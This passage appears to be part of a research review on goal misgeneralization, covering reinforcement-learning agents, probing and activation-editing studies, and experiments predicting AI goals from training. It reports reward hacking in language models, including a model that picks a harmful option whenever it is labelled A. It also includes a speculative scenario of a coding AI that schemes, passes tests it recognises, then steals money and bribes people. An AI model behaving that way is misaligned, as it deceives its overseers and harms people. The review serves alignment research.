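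A natural interpretation is that the agent cared about colour more than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) tested this on more than 1,000 agents in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They first noticed that the original test's software shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this difference, and the first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

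They then trained 100 agents in the same way except for the random seed, which determines a network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. Most agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many preferred the line and others the gem. This seems to be because of how computers store colour. An agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line by using either. On a black background, an agent that relies on the red grid can't see a green line, but it can see a yellow gem.

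When Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered agents a red line and a green line on black backgrounds, the agents divided roughly evenly between them. An agent's choice between the two lines accounted for a little over half of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so other factors must also have affected that preference. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one navigated competently and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

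"It wants yellow things" was therefore a rough summary of something more arbitrary. The better description came partly from knowing how the images reach the agent, which is knowledge from Dennett's design stance. The seeds also make it harder to predict behaviour from goals. Agents with the same design and the same kind of training can perform equally well in training and still pursue different things outside it, so testing one agent may reveal little about another.

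### How much variety is enough

In CoinRun, changing 2 per cent of the training levels was enough to prevent most of the failures. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, found that the share needed differs between games. They rebuilt the cheese maze and the keys-and-chests game in simpler form and added a maze in which the cheese usually sits on a dish. They then varied the share of training levels in which pursuing the proxy goal reduces the agent's reward. With ordinary training, agents in the first two games misgeneralized until this share reached about 10 per cent. In the maze with the dish, about 1 per cent was enough to prevent misgeneralization.

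Their theory shows why rare exceptions may have little effect. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1 and that a share α of training levels separates the two goals. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most α on average, because it loses nothing in the other levels. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best possible score, it accepts this one whenever α is no larger than ε, as when α is 0.01 and ε is 0.02. If every level separates the goals after release, and the policy loses more than 0.5 in each, its average loss rises from at most 0.01 to more than 0.5.

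Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead concentrated training on the levels where the agent's regret, the gap between its score and the best possible score, was largest. They proved that a policy whose greatest expected regret is close to the minimum can't misgeneralize on any mix of the levels considered. In their experiments, the strongest version of the method worked at every nonzero share they tested when it could calculate the best possible score exactly. When it had to estimate that score, it did worse on keys and chests than ordinary training did.

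The method also needs a way to produce the unusual levels and a correct reward for them. A developer could use it on the parcel robot only if the simulated post room could generate medicine with white labels, though the developer wouldn't have to know in advance that labels are the problem.

### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization with the agent and device mixtures that Orseau and colleagues used to classify the moving triangle. Let τ be the path that a system takes through its environment. Under their Definition 2.1, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average over its paths there:

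p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

The two sides are the path's probabilities under the agent and device descriptions. An observer can then work out which goal the system appears to pursue:

η(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) × η(R)

Here η(R) is the weight that the observer gave to reward R beforehand, and η(R | τ) is its weight after seeing the path.

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on artificial paths across a 20 by 20 grid. Some paths led directly to where the goal used to be, like the mouse that went to the empty corner, and the calculation gave these a 99.99 per cent probability of coming from an agent. It gave about 7 per cent to paths that imitated a system that had memorised one route and moved at random whenever it was off that route. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. For CoinRun and the mazes, they proposed a goal after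 watching what the agents did.

Shah and colleagues offer a definition that covers any learning system. They count a system as capable of a task if people can quickly tune it to do that task well, compared with teaching it from scratch. They count its behaviour as consistent with a goal if the system already does the task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization then occurs if, in the new setting, three conditions hold:

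- the system has the capabilities it needs to achieve the intended goal;
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

One of their examples is an agent that earns rewards by visiting coloured spheres in the right order. In training, a partner often showed it the order, and the agent learned to follow. The researchers then replaced this partner with one that always took a wrong order. The agent followed the new partner too and accumulated penalties, although its inputs included its past rewards, so it could in principle have detected the mistake. It still moved skilfully around the obstacles. When the researchers instead flipped its view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which was a capability failure.

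In another example, an agent gathered apples while monsters chased it. It could pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster. Training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were around for nearly all of them, so shields were very useful. In games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been gathering apples. It did not prefer shields completely, and its behaviour was somewhere between pursuing the intended goal and pursuing the most mistaken one. An agent trained on games of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like one trained on games of 200.

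The same behaviour can count as goal misgeneralization under one definition but not the other. Suppose the parcel robot's camera detects only the colour of labels, so nobody could quickly tune the robot to recognise medicine any other way. If it refrigerates red-labelled books in a new hospital, it meets the first definition because it is acting in a goal-directed way and earning little reward. Under the second, this is a capability failure, because the robot couldn't have achieved the intended goal.

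Neither definition requires the system to represent a goal internally. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization only in terms of rewards and paths, and they note that it can happen in a system that doesn't search internally for ways to achieve an objective. Shah and colleagues took their idea of a consistent goal from Dennett's intentional stance, and they state that the system need not represent the goal internally or desire to pursue it. An instrumentalist can therefore describe everything in these experiments without claiming anything about what is inside the agents.

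Shah and colleagues' definition also makes goals relative to a setting. In training, the CoinRun agent's behaviour was consistent with both getting the coin and reaching the end, but in the test it was consistent only with reaching the end. A realist would say that nothing in the agent changed between training and the test, so it never had the goal of getting the coin. Interpretationists can say the same, as they can about the parcel robot.

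### Whether these agents have goals

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, judged the evidence for goal misgeneralization to be speculative. All the examples came from demonstrations, some with very crude differences between training and test. Hadshar also objected that researchers could observe only what the systems did, so they could not know what goal, if any, a system had learned. In Hadshar's view, the examples conclusively showed only "behavioral or functional" goal misgeneralization. Victoria Krakovna, one of Shah's co-authors, agreed in an interview for the review, where she said that she used the term more as a shorthand and that a system might just be following the wrong heuristic.

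One of Shah and colleagues' own examples shows why this is plausible. They gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of sums with two unknown quantities, in which the computer asks for each value and then answers. When they gave it the sum 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was. They describe the model as having the goal of asking at least one question before it answers. An equally natural description is that it copied a habit from the examples.

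The two accounts of the CoinRun agent predict different behaviour in a level where the only route to the far end first leads left. An agent with only a habit of pushing right and jumping when something is in the way should fail there, while one that has the goal of reaching the far end and can plan a route should go left. The permeable wall could not distinguish them, because both kinds of agent would run straight through it.

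Researchers can now answer part of Hadshar's objection by looking inside the systems. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents evidence that an agent trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban plans internally, though it leaves open whether agents in general learn to do so. Other researchers have studied the internals of a network trained to find cheese in a maze. Ngo and colleagues describe a system as planning towards internally represented goals if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to certain favoured outcomes. They consider it an open question how far existing systems do this without a built-in planner, but they expect it to become much more common.

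There is also better behavioural evidence that such agents have more than a few unrelated habits. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) gave each object a single score and used the scores to predict which of two objects a maze agent would choose more often. The predictions were correct for about 90 per cent of new pairs. They also found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

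Hadshar also noted that a wrong goal is often hard to distinguish from a lack of ability. For example, a program that has learned to treat skin lesions photographed beside a ruler as malignant will simply be bad at detecting cancer. Two 2026 experiments on language models separated wrong goals from lack of ability more clearly. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar trained models on multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the correct answer was always option A, much as the coin was always at the end of the level. They then tested the models with the correct answers in random positions.

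Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94 per cent of the time and got 31 per cent of the answers right. After the same training with shuffled answers, it chose A 26 per cent of the time and got 82 per cent right. Some models could clearly still do the mathematics. Another language model judged Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning and found that in about 66 per cent of the problems the reasoning supported the correct answer but Qwen2.5-3B chose a wrong option, usually A. A stricter check, which looked only for the correct number in the reasoning, gave a figure of 19 per cent. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly resisted the shortcut.

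Mishra and colleagues also gave models a choice between a harmful action and honest work. One small model chose the harmful action 84 per cent of the time when it was option A, and never when it was option B. The model had evidently learned something about the letter A and nothing about harm. But choosing A is such a simple rule that describing the model as a device works at least as well as describing it as an agent. The result is strong evidence that a system can keep an ability without using it as intended, but weak evidence that the system has acquired a goal.

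Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) constructed an even sharper contrast in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They first taught a small model to answer as one of two characters, Alice or Bob. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. They then rewarded the model for correct answers to questions labelled A. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on those questions and fell from 40 per cent to zero on questions labelled B, although the questions differed only in their labels. The training had made the model almost always answer as Alice. A lack of ability can't explain the refusals, but the researchers had trained both characters into the model themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce anything similar.

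The complaint that researchers stage their examples still has some force. Shah and colleagues found the agent that follows its partner "in the wild", as an existing system that nobody had designed to fail this way, and a commenter in the online discussion *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?* wrote that it took no coaxing. But somebody still had to introduce the misleading partner. Their other example found in the wild is less certain. The chatbot model InstructGPT gave detailed advice on shoplifting, but the people who rated its answers in training were told to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so training may have rewarded this advice.

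Hadshar also raised the possibility that the distinction between behavioural and "actual" goal misgeneralization is misplaced. If a sufficiently capable system acts as though it has a harmful goal, it is misaligned for practical purposes, whatever its internal representations look like. This is a good reason for developers to act on behavioural evidence of harm, but it helps less with forecasting, where the difference between a habit and a goal can matter.

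### Predicting the failure in advance

In CoinRun, the designers' best description of the agent's behaviour in training was that it wanted the coin, which turned out to be wrong. Tests with randomly placed coins suggested that the agent was heading for the end of the level, and a test with a permeable wall showed that it was moving right. An instrumentalist can point out that neither correction required positing an inner goal. But each came only after somebody had changed the environment and observed the agent's behaviour.

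People did anticipate some of the failures from the training conditions. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger had suggested the cheese maze, and Matthew Barnett, also a safety researcher, the keys-and-chests game, before Langosco and colleagues built them. Anyone who knows that the cheese is always in the corner during training can see that an agent might learn to go to the corner. Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity. Someone who recognises the ambiguity can list possible goals but cannot tell from it which one the agent will learn. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their account has the same limit, and that a prediction would require a better understanding of which solutions training favours.

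Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad advice on one subject, can make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict this.

Discovering a system's goal by trial is acceptable when the worst result is a missed coin. Shah and colleagues imagine a much more capable system that writes software and learns to want people to click the button that accepts its work. For a long time, the best way to get those clicks is to write useful code, so its record is excellent. Eventually it learns enough about computers and its own situation to steal money and bribe people to click. Like a schemer, it waits until it is confident that its developers won't notice. The story is deliberately speculative, but such a system could pass any behavioural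 test that it recognised as a test, so its goal might not be revealed until it stole the money.

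## Whether looking inside a model predicts what it will do

In CoinRun, researchers learned what the agent was pursuing only by changing the levels and watching it. Realists about goals hope to learn this earlier by examining the network itself. In one respect this is easier than studying a brain, because researchers can record and change any number a network computes. But the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent, and a structure that looks like a goal may have little influence on what the system does.

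Internal evidence comes from a system's weights and activations. To use it, researchers have to find a structure that corresponds to something like a goal or a plan, then check that changing the structure changes the system's behaviour. To help with safety, the structure should also let them predict behaviour in new conditions better than they could from past behaviour alone. Many studies have found such structures, and some have redirected a system by editing them, but few have compared predictions based on the structures with predictions based on past behaviour.

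### Probing and activation editing

When a network processes an input, each of its artificial neurons produces a number called an activation. A probe is a small, separate classifier trained to read information from these activations. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes how a researcher might use one to look for a representation of truth in a language model. The researcher gives the model sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", records the activations in one layer, and trains the probe to classify each sentence as true or false from those activations alone. If the probe also classifies new sentences correctly, the activations must contain information that correlates with truth.

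The simplest probe is linear. If g is the list of activations, the probe learns a list of weights w_k for each label k, calculates the score w_k · g, and picks the label with the highest score. A more powerful probe can find information that the network stores in a more complicated form, but it may compute the answer itself. One safeguard is to train a second probe on the raw input and see whether it does as well.

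A network may also contain information it doesn't use, so researchers edit the activations to see whether the behaviour changes. They can add w_k to g, which should make the network act as if label k applied. They can also replace some activations with ones recorded on a different input, which is known as activation patching or resampling. If the behaviour changes in the expected way, the edited activations are among its causes.

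### The cheese in the maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of the networks that had learned to go to the corner where the cheese used to be. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in a five-by-five region at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

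The researchers first studied the network's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner divide at a junction, and tried to predict which way it would go. A simple statistical model used three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the junction to the cheese in steps, and from the junction to the cheese in a straight line. It was right 82.4 per cent of the time, while always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4 per cent. The straight-line distance mattered even after allowing for the number of steps, which suggests that the network is more likely to head for cheese that is nearby, even when a wall is in the way.

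Mini and colleagues then looked at 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. In 11 of these channels, the activations were high where the cheese was. Setting a single activation in one channel to a high value often made the network go to the matching place instead of to the real cheese. In another test, they replaced the activations in all 11 channels with ones from other mazes. This changed the network's most likely move at the junction in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

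The channels clearly help cause the behaviour. It is less clear that they amount to a goal, because editing them makes the network act as if the cheese were somewhere else. This is more like changing a belief about where the cheese is than a desire for it. An agent that avoided cheese would need to track its location too. Mini and colleagues also subtracted a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze, and found that this often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network.

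Other edits had effects that surprised the researchers. Subtracting the cheese vector made the network less likely to go to the cheese, but adding the vector did not make it more likely to. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the network there, but subtracting it did not keep the network away. Moving the real cheese redirected the network more reliably than any edit, so the network must also track cheese outside the 11 channels.

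The researchers therefore found an internal cause of the agent's behavior and used it to control the agent, but they best predicted which goal it would pursue from the layout of the maze. They could not have made that prediction from the training record either. They had to watch the network in thousands of mazes unlike those it was trained on.

### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. Bush and colleagues, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays the game well even though its designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a planning procedure.

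The researchers trained linear probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". The correct answers came from the agent's later actions. Each probe used only the 32 activations at the square's position, but did far better than probes trained on the raw board. Across the whole board, the probes' predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These plans often contained mistakes, which the agent nearly always corrected later. The plans also improved when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

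To test whether the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the vector for "never" to the squares along the short route, and a vector pointing towards the long route where that route began. The agent then walked the long way and solved the level in 90 to 99 per cent of trials, depending on the layer edited. Similar edits made it push a box the long way in 56 to 81 per cent of trials. Random vectors of about the same size succeeded in 28 to 34 per cent of the walking trials and 4 to 32 per cent of the box trials.

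Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of how a Sokoban network builds its plans. The network stores future pushes in particular channels. The weights connecting these channels encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a world model. These weights extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so a different route can form.

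This is strong evidence that the network contains plans that guide its actions. Finding a plan to push a box onto a target should help an observer predict the agent's next few moves, but it doesn't show whether the agent is seeking targets or some other feature that targets always had in training.

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) measured how much looking inside an agent improves predictions of what it will do. They trained one network to predict another's next five moves, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. One of the agents was MuZero, which plans by trying out moves in a learned model of the game. A predictor given only MuZero's current position and move was right 40 per cent of the time. When it also received the sequence of moves that MuZero had explored most, it was right 87 per cent of the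 time. For an agent of the kind that Bush and colleagues studied, access to the activations improved predictions only moderately. It also brought a moderate improvement for an agent that shows no sign of planning, so the improvement for the first agent may not have come from its plans.

Chung and colleagues also painted a random empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five moves. The activations of these two agents did not help with this prediction. The blue square had no effect on the agents' reward, so they may not have learned to represent it. This could be a problem for safety, because a system may also fail to represent the events that most concern an overseer.

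Chung and colleagues also trained a simulator of the game, ran a copy of the agent in it for five moves, and gave the result to the predictor. For the two agents without explicit plans, this method produced better predictions than MuZero's plans had for MuZero. When the researchers made the simulator less accurate, its predictions of the agents' next moves generally worsened more than predictions based on explicit plans. A copied agent may act differently if a poor simulator shows it strange positions, whereas a plan can still be informative when the model behind it is inaccurate.

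These results fit instrumentalism fairly well. An observer who can simulate the new situation accurately may not need to understand the agent's internals, and internal plans become more useful for prediction when accurate simulation is impossible. However, the test levels were of the same general kind as the training levels. Bush and colleagues showed their agent forming sensible plans in more unusual levels, such as ones with extra boxes or with walls that appeared partway through, but these were individual examples, with no comparison between forecasts from the plans and forecasts from past behaviour.

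### A language model in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues used behavioural tests and probes to study GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model received a small grid written out as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal square. It made more mistakes as the grids got larger and more crowded with walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout.

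In some grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. Only about 3 per cent of its moves were non-optimal, but 75 per cent of those went towards the key, though some would have done so by chance. A further experiment offered two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent, compared with 76 per cent when the same grids had no key.

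Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned during training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in its instructions. Its performance on grids with locked doors would not have revealed this, because fetching the key was the right thing to do there.

The probes tested whether the model's activations encoded a map of the grid. Each probe took some of the activations and the coordinates of a square, and classified the square as agent, goal, wall or empty. A nonlinear probe was right about 70 per cent of the time. On 11-by-11 grids it reached 76 per cent, while a linear probe reached 39 per cent. The probes usually identified the squares with the agent and the goal, but they gave neighbouring squares the same labels and often missed walls. Accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent after the model had written out its reasoning,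 perhaps because by then it was representing its next move more than the layout.

An imprecise internal map could explain some of the model's mistakes. If the map places the goal one square too far left, a move that is wrong on the real grid may be right on the map. On average, 58 per cent of the model's non-optimal moves were optimal on the map decoded from it. This comparison helps separate a faulty belief from a missing goal, but the decoded map was not the better predictor overall. Averaged across grid sizes, 87 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid and 83 per cent on the decoded map. Allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal raised the decoded map's figure above the real grid's, but it also gave each move more chances to count as optimal.

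The researchers could also decode parts of the model's plans. Their best decoder predicted the first move correctly 66 per cent of the time from the activations after reasoning. It predicted the first five moves correctly 7 per cent of the time from the activations before reasoning, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. But random guessing is a weak baseline, because someone who knew the goal and expected the model to take a shortest route would also do much better than chance.

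Editing was much less successful than in the maze and Sokoban studies. Patching changed the model's choice of move only when the researchers patched every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Patching a single layer at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect. The researchers had found information about the grid but had not shown that the model used it to choose its moves.

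The probes also do not explain the detours to the key, because Arghal and colleagues ran them only on grids with a single goal and no key. Probing the model on grids with a key might show whether it represents a useless key as a second goal or misunderstands what the key is for.

### Causes as predictors

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether it matters for prediction that an internal feature is a cause of the model's behavior. They tried to predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, would answer a question correctly. One task asked whether an item's price lay between two limits. They then changed the questions in ways that should not affect the answer, such as adding typos or replacing the dollar sign with the lira sign.

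To answer such a question, the model has to compare the price with each limit. Earlier research had found activations that carry the results of these comparisons. Huang and colleagues copied those activations from a new question into the model while it was working on familiar questions. If the model's answers changed in the way the copied results implied, the researchers predicted that it would answer the new question correctly. They compared this method, called counterfactual simulation, with ordinary probes and the model's confidence.

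Each method's score was how often it ranked a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. On familiar price questions, an ordinary probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation 0.91. When the currency changed, the probe scored 0.63 and counterfactual simulation 0.86. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of ten tests with altered questions. Many internal features predicted correct answers on familiar questions. The few that still did so on altered questions were mostly features that affected the model's answers.

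This is good evidence for the realist's claim that predictions based on causes hold up better in new circumstances. It also shows why accurate probes are not enough, since the ordinary probe was slightly better until the conditions changed. But Huang and colleagues were predicting whether answers would be correct, not what a system would pursue. Their method also depends on already knowing how the model does the task. They had only a rough idea of this for an exam covering many subjects, and on familiar questions from that exam their method did no better than the model's own confidence. Audits of language models with planted objectives come closer to a similar test for goals.

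### Classifying goal-directedness

Xu and Rivera tried to detect goal-directedness without looking for any particular goal. They fine-tuned copies of the language model Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, using either "dense" training, in which every piece of the text counted towards the score, or "sparse" training, in which only one randomly chosen piece did. They meant sparse training to stand in for a goal that is rarely rewarded, which an agent might have to look far ahead to achieve.

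Xu and Rivera then trained a classifier to use a model's activations to tell which of the two kinds it was. The classifier also worked on models fine-tuned on a different set of problems. It rated those scored on one piece of text as the most sparsely trained, followed by those scored on ten and then those scored on everything. This shows that the training method leaves a trace that a classifier can recognise in models fine-tuned on other problems, but not that the trace is goal-directedness. A model scored on one random piece of each text has no obvious need to look further ahead than a model scored on all of it. Xu and Rivera also did not edit the activations or test whether the models with higher ratings pursued anything more persistently.

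Rajcic and Søgaard object that such classifiers, like the behavioural measures, cannot determine where one goal ends and another begins. They also argue that different networks can pursue the same goal by different internal means. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. A classifier trained to identify each network's task from its weights did no better than chance.

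The experiment is weak evidence about goals, because sorting points into two groups is hardly pursuing a goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the problem may come from the kind of classifier they used. Still, a researcher can't assume that a probe that detects cheese in one network will detect it in another. A realist can accept this, because the claim that a system's goal causes its behaviour doesn't imply that every system represents the same goal in the same way.

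In another of their examples, a mouse learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They conclude that an agent's goal may depend partly on its surroundings and not be completely encoded inside it. But the incomplete inner description may be more useful for prediction, because an observer who knew only that the mouse was looking for something yellow could predict what it would do with a yellow sponge.

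### The hospital planner

The hospital planner from *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* poses a harder problem for realism, since its inner objective is in plain view: it picks whichever of a language model's plans a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Suppose, with invented figures, that it has these kinds of plan to choose from:

| Kind of plan | Share of the language model's proposals | Estimated risk of a lawsuit |
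|---|---|---|
| Ordinary operation | About 95 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Operation with extra checks | 5 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Constant cleaning and no operation | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 per cent |
| Blackmail to cancel all surgery | 1 in a billion | 5 per cent |

If the language model proposes one plan, the system will almost certainly choose an ordinary operation. With 100 plans, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one includes extra checks, and about a 1 per cent chance that one consists of constant cleaning. The system will therefore nearly always choose extra checks, and an observer might think it really wants to avoid lawsuits. With 100,000 plans, it will almost certainly find a cleaning plan and stop operating on patients. It won't choose blackmail even if the language model proposes it, because the classifier gives blackmail a worse score.

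Belrose and Pope attribute the scores to the simple features the classifier learned for separating safe plans from risky ones in old hospital records. A plan full of cleaning and checking has more of the safe features than any real operation, while a plan that mentions blackmail does not. They conclude that the inner objective works more like an adjustment to what the language model was already likely to propose than like the system's true goal. If so, "minimise the chance of a lawsuit" would poorly describe what the whole system does.

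A realist can reply that this description was also wrong about the inside of the system. The classifier measures how closely a plan resembles the safe plans in old records, and the system is very good at finding plans that score well. Its objective was mislabelled, but it still caused the behaviour. The forecast about cleaning also came from knowing the system's internal structure. Someone who had only watched the planner choose among 100 proposals would probably have expected more careful surgery when the number of proposals rose.

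This reply preserves the idea that inner causes predict new behaviour, but it means the realist can no longer find a part labelled "objective" and infer the system's goal from that label. An instrumentalist can add that once an observer knows the proposals and the scores, calling the result a goal does not improve the forecast. The observer has then returned to what Dennett calls the design stance.

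Belrose and Pope concede that real systems are very unlikely to search in such a simple way, but they expect any inner search to depend on similar scores. How far the example generalises may depend on what a system scores. The planner scores the wording of a plan, so it cannot discover that blackmail would prevent lawsuits. A system that predicted and scored the consequences of its plans might discover this. MuZero chooses its moves using learned predictions of rewards and values, and its plans were very informative about what it would do next.

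### Reading beliefs and desires

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that interpretability research should aim to describe AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes. These are attitudes towards a proposition, such as belief, desire and degree of confidence. Believing that it is hot outside is one example. People mostly explain each other this way, and Chalmers thinks such explanations are likely to be central for AI too. He proposes "thought logging" as a central challenge, which is to build a system that records all of an AI system's relevant attitudes over time.

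A search for goals alone would not distinguish the two medical systems that shared a goal but had different world models. A complete log would also include their beliefs, revealing the difference before either system treated a patient. Current methods are far from providing such a log. The maze channels might contain part of a belief about where the cheese is, and the Sokoban probes detect something like an intention, but in both studies researchers chose in advance what to look for.

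Friedman and Duede doubt that internal evidence can establish attitudes such as belief without extensive evidence from behaviour. One of their examples is the difference between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. A belief should respond to evidence and stay much the same across situations, while what someone accepts can change with the stakes. Either state could affect a model's answers and produce a pattern that a probe can read. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to vary the evidence and the stakes and watch what the model does.

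Part of the worry is about the labels that researchers give to probes. A probe trained to recognise true sentences may have learned to recognise sentences that most people believe, if the two nearly always coincide in the training examples. Some probes for truth fail on sentences containing "not". Labels can also affect what researchers find. In networks that play the board game Othello, labelling the pieces as "black" and "white" gave very different results from labelling them as "mine" and "yours".

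Friedman and Duede draw a parallel with neuroscience. Some fish find their way in the dark by producing electric fields, and researchers studied how these fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. The researchers realised only after watching the fish hunt that such signals mainly come from other fish, while prey produces narrower ones. When they tried narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism in the fish that they would otherwise have missed.

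The studies of AI systems also depend on behaviour. The Sokoban probes were trained on the agent's later moves, and Mini and colleagues judged their edits by where the network went. But internal evidence isn't redundant. Huang and colleagues used familiar questions to identify the activations that mattered, then used those activations to help predict answers to unfamiliar ones. Friedman and Duede themselves accept that internal methods may produce important results, although they expect behaviour to matter more.

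Their argument is strongest where the evidence from behaviour is ambiguous. Suppose engineers train a probe to detect medicine in the parcel robot's network, using parcels from the old post room. All the medicine there has red labels, so a probe that is always right may be detecting redness. The engineers could settle this by giving the network a picture of white-labelled medicine and checking the probe, but then they could also see directly whether the robot would choose the refrigerator. The network's internals would be more useful to engineers who had not thought of changing the labels. If they traced the activations that send a parcel to the refrigerator and found that these depended on colour, they would know which picture to try.

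## Predicting goals from how a system was trained

The engineers could try to predict how the parcel robot will treat white-labelled medicine without testing it or examining its network. They know which parcels it handled in training, in what order, and what earned it a point. If they also knew how training shapes what a robot pursues, they could predict its behaviour before training it, and change the training if they disliked the prediction.

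Belrose and Pope argue that an observer can often infer a goal from the training data, and the behavioural selection model identifies which motives training would reward. But when two goals earn the same reward, neither approach provides a rule for predicting which one the system will learn. Brown and Young looked for such a rule by training 298 small agents in mazes.

### Choices between two objects

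Each agent saw an image of an eight-by-eight maze and earned one point for reaching the goal object, with a small penalty for every other move. The goal was always the same kind of object, such as a red cross. There were 12 possible goals, made from three colors (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal. They then trained copies of each agent further on each of the eight red or black goals, which produced 96 more agents. The other 190 agents had a distractor, an object that earned nothing, in some of their training mazes.

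Each test maze contained two objects, and Brown and Young recorded which one the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 moves. They added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent was tested on each pair 100 times. An agent trained only to reach red crosses might have to choose between a blue cross and a red ring, though it had never been rewarded for reaching either.

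The agents could have behaved erratically, but their choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent would prefer A to B with this probability:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.73 per cent of those remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often.

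Brown and Young fitted the scores to choices in the test mazes, which were already out-of-distribution. The figure therefore shows that an observer who has seen some of an agent's choices in new conditions can predict others. It doesn't show that watching the agent in training would have been enough, because an agent that valued crosses and one that valued red things would both have gone to the red cross in training.

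The scores also showed that an agent's training history affected its choices. An agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, but one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red things. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage never rewarded reaching them. When the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and left it with much less interest in the new feature. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences.

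### Simulating what training does to preferences

Brown and Young's method of prediction, which they call latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. It describes an object by a list φ with an entry for each of the four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and a 0 for everything else. The ten numbers that describe the agent form another list, w. The value that the agent places on an object is:

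V(φ) = φ · Sw

S is the saliency matrix, a table of numbers that controls how quickly each feature gains value in training and how far training on one feature affects the value of others. If a maze contains objects a and b, the probability that the agent goes to a is:

P(a) = e^V(a) / (e^V(a) + e^V(b) + 1)

The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither object. If there is only one object, the formula loses the term for b.

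To simulate a stage of training, the method repeatedly changes w in the direction that most increases the following quantity, where P is the probability of reaching the goal:

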